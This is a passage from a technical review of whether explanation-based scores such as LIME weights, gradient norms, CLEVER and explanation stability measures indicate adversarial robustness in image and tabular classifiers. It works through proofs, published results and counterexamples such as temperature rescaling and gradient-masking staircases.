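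3. The trained networks (strictly, some subsequence of them) approach an optimal classifier f that minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}.$$

Here μ is the density of the data, $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large the weights of a two-layer network must be to represent f, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to ε. The integral is the average ℓ1 gradient norm. Step 3 takes most of the mathematical work, because minimisers of a sequence of problems don't automatically approach a minimiser of the limiting problem.

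The proof assumes that the data has a continuous density for each class and nonzero density everywhere, that the loss changes at a bounded rate, and that constant classifiers are not optimal. It also assumes that a function of the right kind achieves the minimum loss. ε must shrink slowly enough as the data and the network grow. For example, $\varepsilon = n^{-1/3}$ is slow enough with n training examples and n hidden units. Real adversarial training uses a fixed cap and many more layers, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks on RobustBench.

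The proof is also limited because the gradient term only breaks ties between classifiers with the lowest expected loss. Under these assumptions, cross-entropy produces no ties, because exactly one output minimises the expected loss at each point, so the gradient term can't affect the limit. The proof is therefore most informative for losses such as the absolute error, and where the data don't determine a single best answer. In Lunk and colleagues' toy example, both labels are equally likely throughout a central square, and adversarial training gives a simple boundary there, while ordinary training gives a jagged one.

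For practical networks, their experiments are better evidence than the theorem. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 using several ℓ∞ caps and five random seeds per cap, and also examined pretrained ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. They plot the average ℓ1 gradient norms but don't report the numbers. Adversarially trained networks had clearly smaller norms and more gradient values close to zero, even with caps small enough to leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Few values were exactly zero.

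For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, they report that the Hoyer sparsity of the gradients was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It rose to 0.20 after adversarial training and to 0.22 with the three-term objective. Underconfidence could make the gradients smaller, but scaling them down wouldn't change their Hoyer sparsity.

When Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 against ℓ2 attacks instead, robustness and the ℓ1 gradient norm changed, but Hoyer sparsity barely did, falling slightly as the cap grew. This fits the example of A and B, where concentration made no difference in ℓ2. An evaluator who used concentration as a robustness score could therefore miss the robustness of a model that its developers had successfully defended against ℓ2 attacks.

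### From gradients to LIME weights

An evaluator without access to gradients can still estimate them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a version of LIME that adds random Gaussian noise to every input value, queries the model on the noisy copies and fits an ordinary linear regression. They prove that with enough samples the weight of value i approaches

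$$\beta_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2},$$

where a is a noisy copy of the input and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is exactly the average gradient over the noisy copies, an explanation known as SmoothGrad. If the model is smooth, the weights approach the gradient at the input itself as σ shrinks. The evaluator can also choose σ to be about as large as the attacker's cap, so that the weights describe the model at roughly the right scale.

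It takes a lot of queries, though. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows slightly faster than the number of input values, and at least as fast as $1/\sigma^4$ when σ is small. They needed far fewer samples than this in their experiments, but plain regression always needs more queries than the input has values.

LIME for tabular data has a similar connection to gradients. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that LIME's weights are proportional to the gradient when the model is linear, although poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

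LIME for images usually replaces whole patches instead of adding small noise, which can hide a difference in robustness. For classifiers A and B above, if we treat each of the four input values as a patch and replace missing values with zero, the LIME weights are (2,0,0,0) for A and (1,1,0,0) for B. Both then have a brittle-score of 0.5, although A is twice as robust in ℓ∞. B's third and fourth weights are as useful to an attacker as its first two, but the LIME weights there are zero because the input values are already zero.

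We can make this more general for linear models. Let M be the largest distance between any pixel and its replacement. With $w_u$ as the model's coefficients, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for the weight $\beta_J$ of a patch gives

$$\sum_J |\beta_J| \;\le\; \sum_u |w_u|\,|x_u - \bar{x}_u| \;\le\; M\,\|w\|_1 .$$

Large LIME weights therefore prove that $\|w\|_1$ is large, and with a known margin they give an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. For example, if the margin is 2, the absolute LIME weights sum to 8, and M is 0.3, an ℓ∞ change of 0.075 is enough to flip the answer. Small LIME weights can't rule out such fragility, even in the simplest case, because $\|w\|_1$ can be much larger than the left-hand side.

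With a neural network, the size of the change to the input also matters. A cap of 8/255 lets an attacker change each pixel by at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If LIME replaces a pixel of brightness 0.8 with a patch average of 0.5, it changes that pixel by about ten times as much. LIME also replaces about half the patches at once.

The network may behave quite differently over these larger steps. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that when a network is very confident, its gradient can be almost zero even though removing part of the image would change its output a lot. LIME then gives large weights where the gradient is small. They also mention random forests, whose output changes only in jumps. A random forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it contains no information about LIME weights or robustness.

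Garreau and Mardaoui measured how closely LIME explanations match integrated gradients in practice. For each image, they took the five patches with the largest positive LIME weights and the five with the largest summed integrated gradients, then divided the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.99 for a one-hidden-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 for a 12-layer one. For three large networks on ImageNet-type photographs, it was 0.43, 0.42 and 0.35. Random choices would give about 0.05, so the connection is real, but it is considerably weaker in larger and more accurate networks.

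These figures are also too favourable for judging a robustness score, because they only compare which patches rank highest. The brittle-score uses the actual values, which Garreau and Mardaoui say were "quite different". This may be why adversarially trained networks have clearly smaller gradients but brittle-scores only about 1% lower.

### Does shrinking the gradient make a model robust?

Adversarial training shrinks gradients, but an evaluator has to infer robustness from a small gradient. That inference fails if other things can shrink the gradient too. The defended networks in Vora and Samala's comparison were adversarially trained, so we can't tell from their results how often a small score would be misleading in a more varied collection of networks.

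A better test is to shrink the gradient directly and then attack the model. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Ross and Doshi-Velez did this by penalising changes in the output as the input varied. Combined with adversarial training, their penalty made models very robust to two early attacks, including FGSM, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

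FGSM is a weak test of such a model because it relies on the gradient that the training has flattened. A model can have a loss gradient near zero at an input and still have an adversarial example close by, which is a form of gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports gradient masking in GAIR-AT, a variant of adversarial training that resisted one of AutoAttack's four attacks much better than the other three.

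*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), whose benchmark includes three gradient-penalised models, describes two signs of gradient masking. One is a very large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under AutoAttack. The other is that the model still classifies some inputs correctly when the attack can change them by any amount, since a working attack should then always succeed.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) provides better evidence that a gradient penalty can work. It trained its main model with a penalty on the norm of the loss gradient and tested it with AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. An extended version of AutoAttack that used over five times as much computation raised the attacker's success by only 0.08%. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the permitted change to the input grew. These results make masking an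 unlikely explanation for the model's robustness, and suggest that gradient size is a cause of robustness and not just a side effect of adversarial training. A small gradient still doesn't show that a model is robust, since GAIR-AT had small gradients at inputs that were not robust.

*Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (Nayyem, Rakin and Wang, 2024) and *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) present versions of the same method, which starts from LIME. It flags a feature as spurious if the feature has a large LIME weight but appears irrelevant to the task, if its gradient is large, or if its LIME weight varies a lot between altered copies of the image. The method then masks the flagged features, penalises their gradients, adds adversarial examples made with FGSM and retrains the network, repeating the cycle several times.

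Nayyem and colleagues report large gains in robustness over an ordinary ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ cap of 0.03, accuracy rose from 21.95% to 50.05% under FGSM and from 2.81% to 39.15% under PGD, which takes many small gradient steps instead of one. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from about 87% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from about 61% to 55% on CIFAR-100.

However, adversarial training alone would likely produce a large improvement, and neither study compares the full method with it, so the LIME component might have contributed a lot or nothing. Neither study used AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so gradient masking could account for part of the gain.

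Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. On CIFAR-100 with a cap of 0.01, the ordinary network's accuracy under PGD is 27.61% in the earlier paper and 23.06% in the later one, although the FGSM figures are identical. Nayyem and colleagues report that the retrained network is around 70% accurate on images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions when there is no attack. Under PGD, they report 90.72% for images with altered brightness and 89.32% for those with speckle noise. An attack shouldn't raise accuracy by 20 points, so the two sets of figures probably come from different networks or different data.

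Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the minimal perturbation by setting the gradients of flagged features to zero, because training has made them small. But an ℓ∞ attacker can perturb every feature at once, so small gradients can add up. If a thousand flagged pixel values each have a gradient of 0.01, together they add 10 to the ℓ1 norm, five times the total for classifier A, even though each looks harmless in an explanation.

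## Can a fragile model get a good score?

A fragile model can get a good score, sometimes very easily. Its developers can shrink the values in its explanations by making its outputs more or less confident, without changing its answers or how much an attacker must change an input to alter them. A model's outputs can also be flat around the points where an evaluator measures them and steep elsewhere. And the interface may alter the outputs before the evaluator sees them.

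### Changing the model's confidence

Developers often divide a classifier's logits by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature moves the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, and a high one moves them closer to each other. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so the model's answers don't change.

A logistic classifier gives the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z/T})$, where the logit z is a weighted sum of the input values and T is the temperature. If the weights have an ℓ1 norm of 40 and an input has a logit of 4, the input's ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 4/40 = 0.1 at every temperature. But the ℓ1 norm of the probability's gradient is 40 × p(1 − p)/T, which depends heavily on T. The last column of the table shows how much the probability falls when the evaluator removes a patch that contributes 2 to the logit, as in occlusion.

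| T | Probability | ℓ1 norm of the probability gradient | Drop after removing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 40 × 0.0007 = 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 40 × 0.018 = 0.71 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 40 × 0.049 = 1.97 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.510 | 40 × 0.0025 = 0.10 | 0.005 |

At T = 0.5 the probability is so close to 1 that small changes to the input barely move it. At T = 100 every probability is close to one half. In both cases the explanation is small, so a score based on its size would rate the classifier as much more robust than at T = 4, although an attacker needs exactly the same change to the input.

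For this classifier, the evaluator can remove the effect of T by using log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which equal z/T. The log-odds margin is 4/T and the ℓ1 norm of the log-odds gradient is 40/T, so dividing the margin by the norm gives 0.1 for any T. This requires logits, or probabilities with enough digits. If the interface rounds 0.9997 to 1.00, the computed log-odds are infinite, and if it returns only labels, the evaluator can't compute them at all. With more than two classes, the evaluator needs the probabilities of both the predicted class and its closest competing class.

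Vora and Samala didn't test a rescaled model. Their paper can be read as saying that they explained logits. If so, dividing the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's logits by 1.0121 would lower its brittle-score from 0.6028 to 0.5956, the same as that of the most robust network in their table, but its robust accuracy would still be zero. Rescaling is therefore an easy way to test any proposed score.

High confidence has made attacks fail on real models too. Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is almost zero when the probability of the correct class is close to 1, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, the model kept 78.94% accuracy, only slightly below its 81.30% on unaltered images. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same kind of attack much more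 effective. When they attacked the difference between logits instead, accuracy fell to about 40%.

Croce and Hein's remedy is a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. For a correctly classified input, its size is

$$\frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits. Any temperature cancels. An evaluator who receives logits or precise probabilities for at least three classes could compute LIME weights for this ratio instead of for a probability, though nobody appears to have tried this as a robustness score.

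*Measuring the False Sense of Security* shows how unreliable gradient size can be as a sign of robustness in real networks. The preprint, which still contains drafting notes, reports the average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient for 25 CIFAR-10 networks. Two of these were undefended ResNet-18 networks with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The one trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) had a gradient norm of 0.254, and the one trained for 100 had 0.068, probably because longer training made it more confident. A weakly defended network with 21% robust accuracy had a norm of 0.052, not much lower than that of the undefended network trained for 100 epochs.

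The network with the smallest norm, 0.0083, had a robust accuracy of 33%. Another network had almost the same norm, 0.0085, and a robust accuracy of 61.5%. The first network classified only 53.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88% for the second, so it started from a much lower accuracy, which a small gradient can't raise.

### The dispute over CLEVER

A robustness score called CLEVER divides the margin by the gradient, as in the log-odds calculation, but looks for the steepest gradient in a whole neighbourhood. It estimates the bound m/L from the previous section, where m is the predicted class's lead over a rival and L is the largest gradient norm of that lead within a distance R of the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compute it as follows:

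1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance R of the image, compute the gradient at each one, and keep the largest norm.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Statistical theory allows only three shapes for the maximum of many random samples, and this is the one with a finite upper end. That upper end is the estimate of L.
4. Divide m by the estimate, and report R instead if the result is larger than R.

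The score is meant to be a lower bound on the minimal perturbation. An attack gives an upper bound, because any adversarial example it finds proves that a change of that size is enough. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ2 score was 0.072, while Carlini and Wagner's strong CW attack needed an average change of 0.195. But on Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, the score was higher than the change found by CW on up to 25% of images. The score can't be a lower bound on those images, although Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small.

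Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. His counterexample takes a fragile network g and puts a staircase function in front of it,

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255},$$

which rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 steps. Pixels in an ordinary 8-bit image already lie on these steps, so the new model g(h(x)) gives the same answer as g to every such image, including adversarial ones. But its gradient is zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps, and randomly chosen points almost surely miss the edges. The estimate of L is zero, and the fragile model gets the highest score that CLEVER can give.

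CLEVER is only meant for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow also describes a version in which a narrow, steep ramp joins each step to the next. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance that any sample lands on one as small as we like. But a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values and CLEVER uses 512,000 samples, so the ramps would have to take up less than about a billionth of each step for every sample to miss them. A ramp that narrow would be a jump in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use.

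Goodfellow argues that computers cause this problem even when nobody adds a staircase. Rounding turns every function that isn't constant into a series of tiny jumps. A sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, can become so saturated that its gradient rounds to zero. He considers it especially serious that these failures give no warning, so an evaluator who gets a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or its gradient has disappeared.

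Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) make three points in their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They always use logits, so saturation at the output doesn't affect the score. They sample many points around the image, so they are likely to escape a small region with misleading gradients. If a model has a known staircase, they compute its outputs with the staircase in place but its gradients as if the staircase weren't there, which works because the staircase function h(x) is close to x.

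They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, with two input transformations that hide gradients. One cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. The table gives average ℓ2 scores for 100 randomly chosen images, excluding any the network misclassified, along with the average change the CW attack needed.

| Class the attacker aims for | No transformation | 3 bits per channel | JPEG | CW attack |
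|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lower the scores by 19% to 28%, so masking gradients doesn't raise the network's score. This handles the staircase example well, but only if the evaluator knows about the staircase. It doesn't solve the problem of silent failures. Using logits helps only with saturation in the network's last step, while Goodfellow was concerned about sigmoid units anywhere inside it.

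Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as a white-box tool for network designers. They accept that a staircase defeats gradients estimated from the differences between a black box's outputs, but they consider this outside CLEVER's intended use. Estimating gradients this way also fails on models made of decision trees. An API user has only the model's outputs, so they can't see whether it has a staircase or compute gradients as if it didn't.

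Gradient masking doesn't always make a model look robust to a score based on gradient size. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a network trained on FGSM examples with a cap of 16/255 had 77% accuracy under FGSM at a cap of 8/255 but 0% under AutoAttack. Its loss rose steeply near each image and then fell again, so the gradient pointed attacks in a useless direction. Its gradient norm was 0.742, the largest of all 25 networks, so the score would have correctly rated it as fragile. The same score would wrongly rate Goodfellow's staircase as robust.

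### Does the objection apply to LIME?

The usual version of LIME for images should give nearly the same weights with or without a fine staircase, because LIME changes pixels by much more than one step. A change from 0.8 to 0.5, as in the earlier example, crosses about 76 of the 255 steps, while the staircase moves each pixel by at most 1/255.

The version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to every pixel is more vulnerable if the noise is small. Suppose the staircase rounds each pixel to the nearest level, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0003. Half a step is about 0.002, so the noise almost never changes a rounded value, and all the estimated weights are zero. Goodfellow's staircase rounds up instead, and the pixels of an 8-bit image lie exactly at the edges of its steps, so any upward noise moves a pixel a full step. For a linear model, the same noise then makes the estimated weights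 about five times too large. Noise about as large as an attacker's cap of 8/255 spans several steps and avoids both errors.

LIME's large changes also have a serious drawback, because they skip regions where the model fails as easily as they skip the staircase. If two models give the same outputs on an image and on every version of it with whole patches replaced, they get the same LIME weights and the same brittle-score, however differently they behave on other images. One might withstand every change of up to 0.1 per pixel while the other fails at a change of 0.001. Apart from the original image, almost none of LIME's queries are within 8/255 of the input, unless the replaced patches were already nearly uniform.

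Ordinary undefended networks may be close to this situation. They often respond sensibly when part of an object disappears, yet fail under changes that a person can't see.

### Averages and worst cases

A LIME weight summarises many random samples, whereas adversarial robustness depends on the single most harmful change. Suppose the earlier logistic classifier's ℓ1 norm of 40 is spread evenly over 3,072 input values. An attacker who moves every value by 0.1 in the worst direction shifts the logit by 4, just enough to reach the boundary. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, the shift has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times 40/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.07$. Reaching the boundary would then take a shift of 55 standard deviations, so random samples with changes of this size will in practice never include a failure.

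LIME with Gaussian noise can still find this classifier's weakness. The output is linear on the log-odds scale, so even harmless samples contain information about every weight, and a regression on them recovers the worst direction. This works only if the model behaves similarly throughout the neighbourhood.

Suppose the gradient norm is 1 in 99.9% of the neighbourhood and 1,000 in the remaining 0.1%. The average norm is about 2. Dividing a margin of 4 by this average suggests that an attacker needs a change of about 2, but the guaranteed lower bound, m/L, is only 0.004. The true minimal perturbation could be anywhere from 0.004 to more than 2, depending on where the steep region lies. A thousand random samples have a 37% chance of missing that region. Even when samples land there, LIME's fit can understate the steepness, because steep slopes in opposite directions partly cancel.

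CLEVER estimates the maximum instead of the average, but it still extrapolates from the points it sampled. *LipBaB* (2021), which introduces a way to compute L exactly for ReLU networks, therefore classes CLEVER as a heuristic approximation, not a bound. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves strong results on how hard it is even to approximate such quantities. Both papers assume access to the weights, so an evaluator who can only query the model is in a worse position.

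Averaging over images can also hide fragility. Suppose two models are linear near each of 100 images and have a margin of 1 on all of them. The first has a gradient norm of 1 on every image. The second has a norm of 0.1 on 90 images and 9.1 on the other 10, so its average is also 1. At a cap of 0.5, the first model's robust accuracy is 100% and the second's is 90%. At a cap of 2, the first model's falls to 0% while the second's stays at 90%. A score that averages the norms is the same for both models, so it can't show which is more robust at either cap.

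### Rounded and altered outputs

So far the evaluator has received the model's exact outputs. Many interfaces round them, which can hide small effects. If an interface reports two decimals, the logistic classifier at T = 0.5 returns 1.00 until its logit falls from 4 to about 2.65. Occlusion therefore gives zero importance to every patch that contributes less than 1.35 to the logit. At T = 100 it misses contributions of up to 2, but at T = 4 it misses only those below about 0.12. Rounding affects LIME less because LIME removes many patches at once, and their combined effect is more likely to change the rounded output.

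Temperature never changes a label, so an evaluator who receives only labels can ignore it. But if the classifier gives every partly greyed image the same label, all the LIME weights are zero and the classifier gets a perfect brittle-score, even though a change of 8/255 could still flip its label.

Some defences go further and deliberately falsify the scores that a model returns. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the logits by a new random number, for example between 0.5 and 10, each time someone queries the model. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the model's accuracy and decision boundary don't change. The paper acknowledges that the defence therefore does nothing against attacks that use only labels.

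Attacks that rely on scores do much worse. With an ℓ∞ cap of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on every image tested against an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its success rate fell to 59.85% when m ranged from 0.5 to 10, and to 43.05% when m ranged up to 1,000. In the second case, an evaluator who used only this attack would wrongly conclude that more than half of the images were safe.

The defence also distorts explanations. Without it, removing the patch that contributes 2 to the logit lowers the logistic classifier's probability by 0.101 at T = 1. With the defence and m between 0.5 and 10, removing the patch lowers the average probability by only 0.013, from 0.997 to 0.984. Single answers with the patch removed also vary with a standard deviation of about 0.045, more than three times the drop the evaluator is trying to measure.

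Repeating the queries reduces the noise but leaves the importance at 0.013, because the average of the distorted probabilities isn't the true probability. Attackers are less affected, since they mainly need to know which of two inputs gets the lower score, and averaging preserves that order in this example. When Dashtbani and colleagues averaged ten answers at each step of Square Attack, its success rate rose from 40.48% to 55.48% for the narrower range of m, but only from 36.34% to 42.53% for the wider one. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough repeated queries could eliminate the effect of the randomness.

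The evaluator can do better by averaging log-odds. When m ranges from 0.5 to 10, their average is 5.25 times the true value. The same factor multiplies the margin and the gradient, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. With three or more classes, Croce and Hein's ratio removes m from each answer without averaging. Both methods require logits or very precise probabilities, because large values of m push the reported probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that rounding would destroy the information.

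Other defences add noise to the input, the logits or the network's internal activations. On the same ResNet-18, noise in the logits reduced Square Attack's success rate to 66.19%. Noise also tends to raise the brittle-score, so this defence could make the model look more robust to an attack but less robust by brittle-score, without changing the underlying network.

An evaluator can detect random alterations by sending the same input twice, but some defences alter the outputs in a fixed way. AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) adjusts the logits so that the loss an attacker sees rises and falls in waves or slopes in the wrong direction. An explanation computed from these outputs could wrongly show that a patch counts against a class it supports. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, Square Attack succeeded 45.80% of the time against the wave version of AAA. When they made the attack reverse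 direction after ten failed steps in a row, it succeeded 81.42% of the time.

These defences distort explanations as a side effect, but a model's owner can also make its LIME and SHAP explanations misleading on purpose.

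## Do stable explanations mean stable predictions?

Besides size and concentration, a robustness score could use the stability of explanations when the input changes slightly, since a model whose explanations change easily might also change its answers easily. Networks trained to resist attacks tend to have more stable explanations, but a stable explanation doesn't guarantee a stable answer. Several studies report a gap between the two, but they measure stability or robustness in ways that make their results hard to interpret.

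### Measures of stability

Write g(x) for the attribution of an input x, and let x′ be an altered copy within a distance r of x. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution, $\|g(x')-g(x)\|$, over all such copies. Average-sensitivity is the mean change over randomly drawn copies. The local Lipschitz measure divides each change by the distance between the two inputs and takes the largest ratio:

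$$\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r}\ \frac{\|g(x')-g(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

Researchers have usually estimated these measures by random sampling, which can badly understate the largest change in the explanation. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, ICCV 2023) compared random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the altered images that change the explanation most. With 500,000 samples each on CIFAR-10, random sampling found an average max-sensitivity of 38.5 and the genetic algorithm found 328.1. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, the figures were 11.3 and 192.2.

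Every altered image needs its own explanation, so at 1,000 LIME samples per explanation, a search of 500,000 altered images would take 500 million queries for a single original. LIME's random sampling also makes two explanations of the same unaltered image differ, so the evaluator has to measure that difference first and allow for it.

For text, evaluators often look only at the highest-ranked words. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose most important word changes when the text changes. Top-k overlap compares the k most important words before and after the change. It divides the number of words the two lists share by the number of different words they contain together, the same ratio that Garreau and Mardaoui used for patches. If two lists of five share four words, they contain six different words, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Multiplying every attribution by ten makes max-sensitivity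 ten times larger but leaves the flip rate and the overlap unchanged. A change in the model's confidence can therefore distort max-sensitivity, just as it distorts explanation size. The flip rate ignores how much the words differ in importance, so it counts a swap between two almost equally important words as a complete change.

### How an explanation and an answer can come apart

Suppose a classifier flags a web address as malicious if the larger of two warning scores is above 0.5. For an address with scores of 0.91 and 0.90, the output depends only on the first score, so the gradient is (1, 0). If the scores change to 0.90 and 0.91, the gradient becomes (0, 1). The most important feature is now the second score instead of the first, and the local Lipschitz ratio is 100, yet an attacker would have to lower both scores by about 0.4 to change the classification.

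Suppose the classifier instead multiplies each score by 10, adds the results and flags the address if the total is above 10. Its gradient is (10, 10) everywhere, so this explanation is perfectly stable. But if both scores are 0.501, the total is 10.02, and lowering each score by 0.001 clears the address.

A model's gradient changes when its output curves, but its answer changes when the output crosses a boundary. Subhash and colleagues note in their survey that an explanation's stability depends partly on the model's curvature, but that some methods produce explanations that change faster than the model does.

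Stability can still be useful in combination with the margin and the gradient. Let m be the predicted class's lead over its closest rival, G the ℓ2 norm of the lead's gradient at the input, and H the fastest rate at which that gradient changes nearby. Within a distance r, the lead can shrink by at most

$$G\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}H\,r^2,$$

so the answer can't change while this is smaller than m. With m = 4 and G = 1, the guaranteed distance is 4 if the gradient never changes, 1.56 if H = 2, and only 0.09 if H = 1,000. Stability therefore indicates how far from the input the evaluator can rely on the gradient. It doesn't replace the margin, and sampling a few neighbours gives only a lower bound on H.

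### Training that improves both

Huang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the robustness of classifications and the robustness of explanations. On each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, they trained networks in five ways: normally, with a penalty on the size of the gradient, with a penalty on the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature), with both penalties, and with adversarial training.

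For 100 images per network, they estimated how often a random change within a fixed radius altered the label, and how often it kept the label but altered the explanation. They counted the explanation as altered if its correlation with the original fell below 0.4. Such events can be far too rare for ordinary sampling, so they used subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, five stages with a probability of 0.1 each give a probability of 0.00001.

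The table shows the natural logarithms of these probabilities. Lower values mean greater robustness, and the procedure stops at −100.

| Training | MNIST: label / explanation | CIFAR-10: label / explanation | CelebA: label / explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −24.28 / −3.87 | −31.55 / −18.63 | −13.77 / −21.58 |
| Gradient penalty | −31.51 / −15.69 | −27.31 / −21.77 | −45.52 / −70.22 |
| Hessian penalty | −33.36 / −21.27 | −76.29 / −99.20 | −74.93 / −100 |
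| Both penalties | −36.96 / −23.79 | −71.65 / −98.49 | −65.95 / −100 |
| Adversarial | −84.15 / −28.67 | −92.57 / −100 | −95.09 / −100 |

For the ordinary MNIST network, −3.87 means that about 2% of random changes kept the label but altered the explanation, while −24.28 means that only about three in 100 billion changed the label. The explanation was far more fragile than the label, even though training improved both.

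If the five networks are ranked by each of the two columns, the Spearman correlation between the rankings is 1.0 on MNIST, 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.89 on CelebA (1 means the orders are identical). Huang and colleagues also measured worst cases with their genetic algorithm, and the correlations for these are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.67 respectively. The worst-case correlations are less reliable because they use the rival class's lead in raw output units, which depend on the scale of each network's outputs.

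These correlations are high, but each is based on only five networks. Four of the five training methods also deliberately smooth the network, so a common cause is likely. Huang and colleagues' theory links the gradient and the Hessian to both kinds of robustness. An evaluator comparing models from different companies can't assume that the models differ mainly in smoothness. Small differences in explanation stability are also uninformative. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty made explanations slightly more stable but labels slightly less stable.

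The genetic algorithm also searched for misclassified images whose explanations stayed as close as possible to those of the original images. For the ordinary networks, the average correlation between the two explanations was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on CelebA. An attacker can therefore change an ordinary network's prediction while leaving the explanation mostly unchanged.

### A broken attack and a relative index

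Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) argue in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* that prediction robustness and explanation stability are distinct. They tested random forests, which average many decision trees, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, on four cybersecurity datasets. Their robustness index is the model's accuracy averaged over ℓ∞ caps from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

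On a dataset of phishing addresses, XGBoost classified 98.1% of unaltered examples correctly. Its robustness index was 0.980 under ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time, so the attack had almost no effect. Under Square Attack, the index was 0.362.

ZOO fails because XGBoost's output, like a random forest's, changes only in jumps. If a tree splits at an address length of 50 characters, it gives the same output for 30 and 31. ZOO then estimates a gradient of zero and moves in an essentially random direction. More queries don't help, since the index stayed the same when Rajhans and Khawarey increased the number of steps from 20 to 200. Square Attack tries larger random changes and keeps the ones that work, so it can get past the regions where the output is constant.

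They then measured how far the model's SHAP values drifted as ZOO altered the inputs, using TreeSHAP, which needs access to the trees. If $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ is the average absolute change in a SHAP value at cap ε, their Explainability Stability Index is

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon .$$

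| Dataset | Model | Robustness index, ZOO | Robustness index, Square Attack | ESI under ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 |
| | XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusion) | Random forest | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| | XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | Random forest | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 |
| | XGBoost | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
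| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | Random forest | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 |
| | XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that perturbations too weak to fool XGBoost can still destabilise its explanations. The example of the two warning scores shows that this is possible, but the ESI divides a model's drift by that model's own maximum, so it measures how early the drift happens, not how large it is. Suppose one model's SHAP values change by 0.001 at the smallest cap and don't change further, while another's drift grows steadily to 10. The first has an ESI near 0 and the second has 0.5, although the second model's final drift is 10,000 times larger.

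XGBoost's 0.056 on HIKARI-2021 may be an extreme case of this. If Rajhans and Khawarey integrate over their ten caps with the trapezoidal rule, as they do for the robustness index, any model whose drift reaches its maximum at the smallest non-zero cap gets 0.056.

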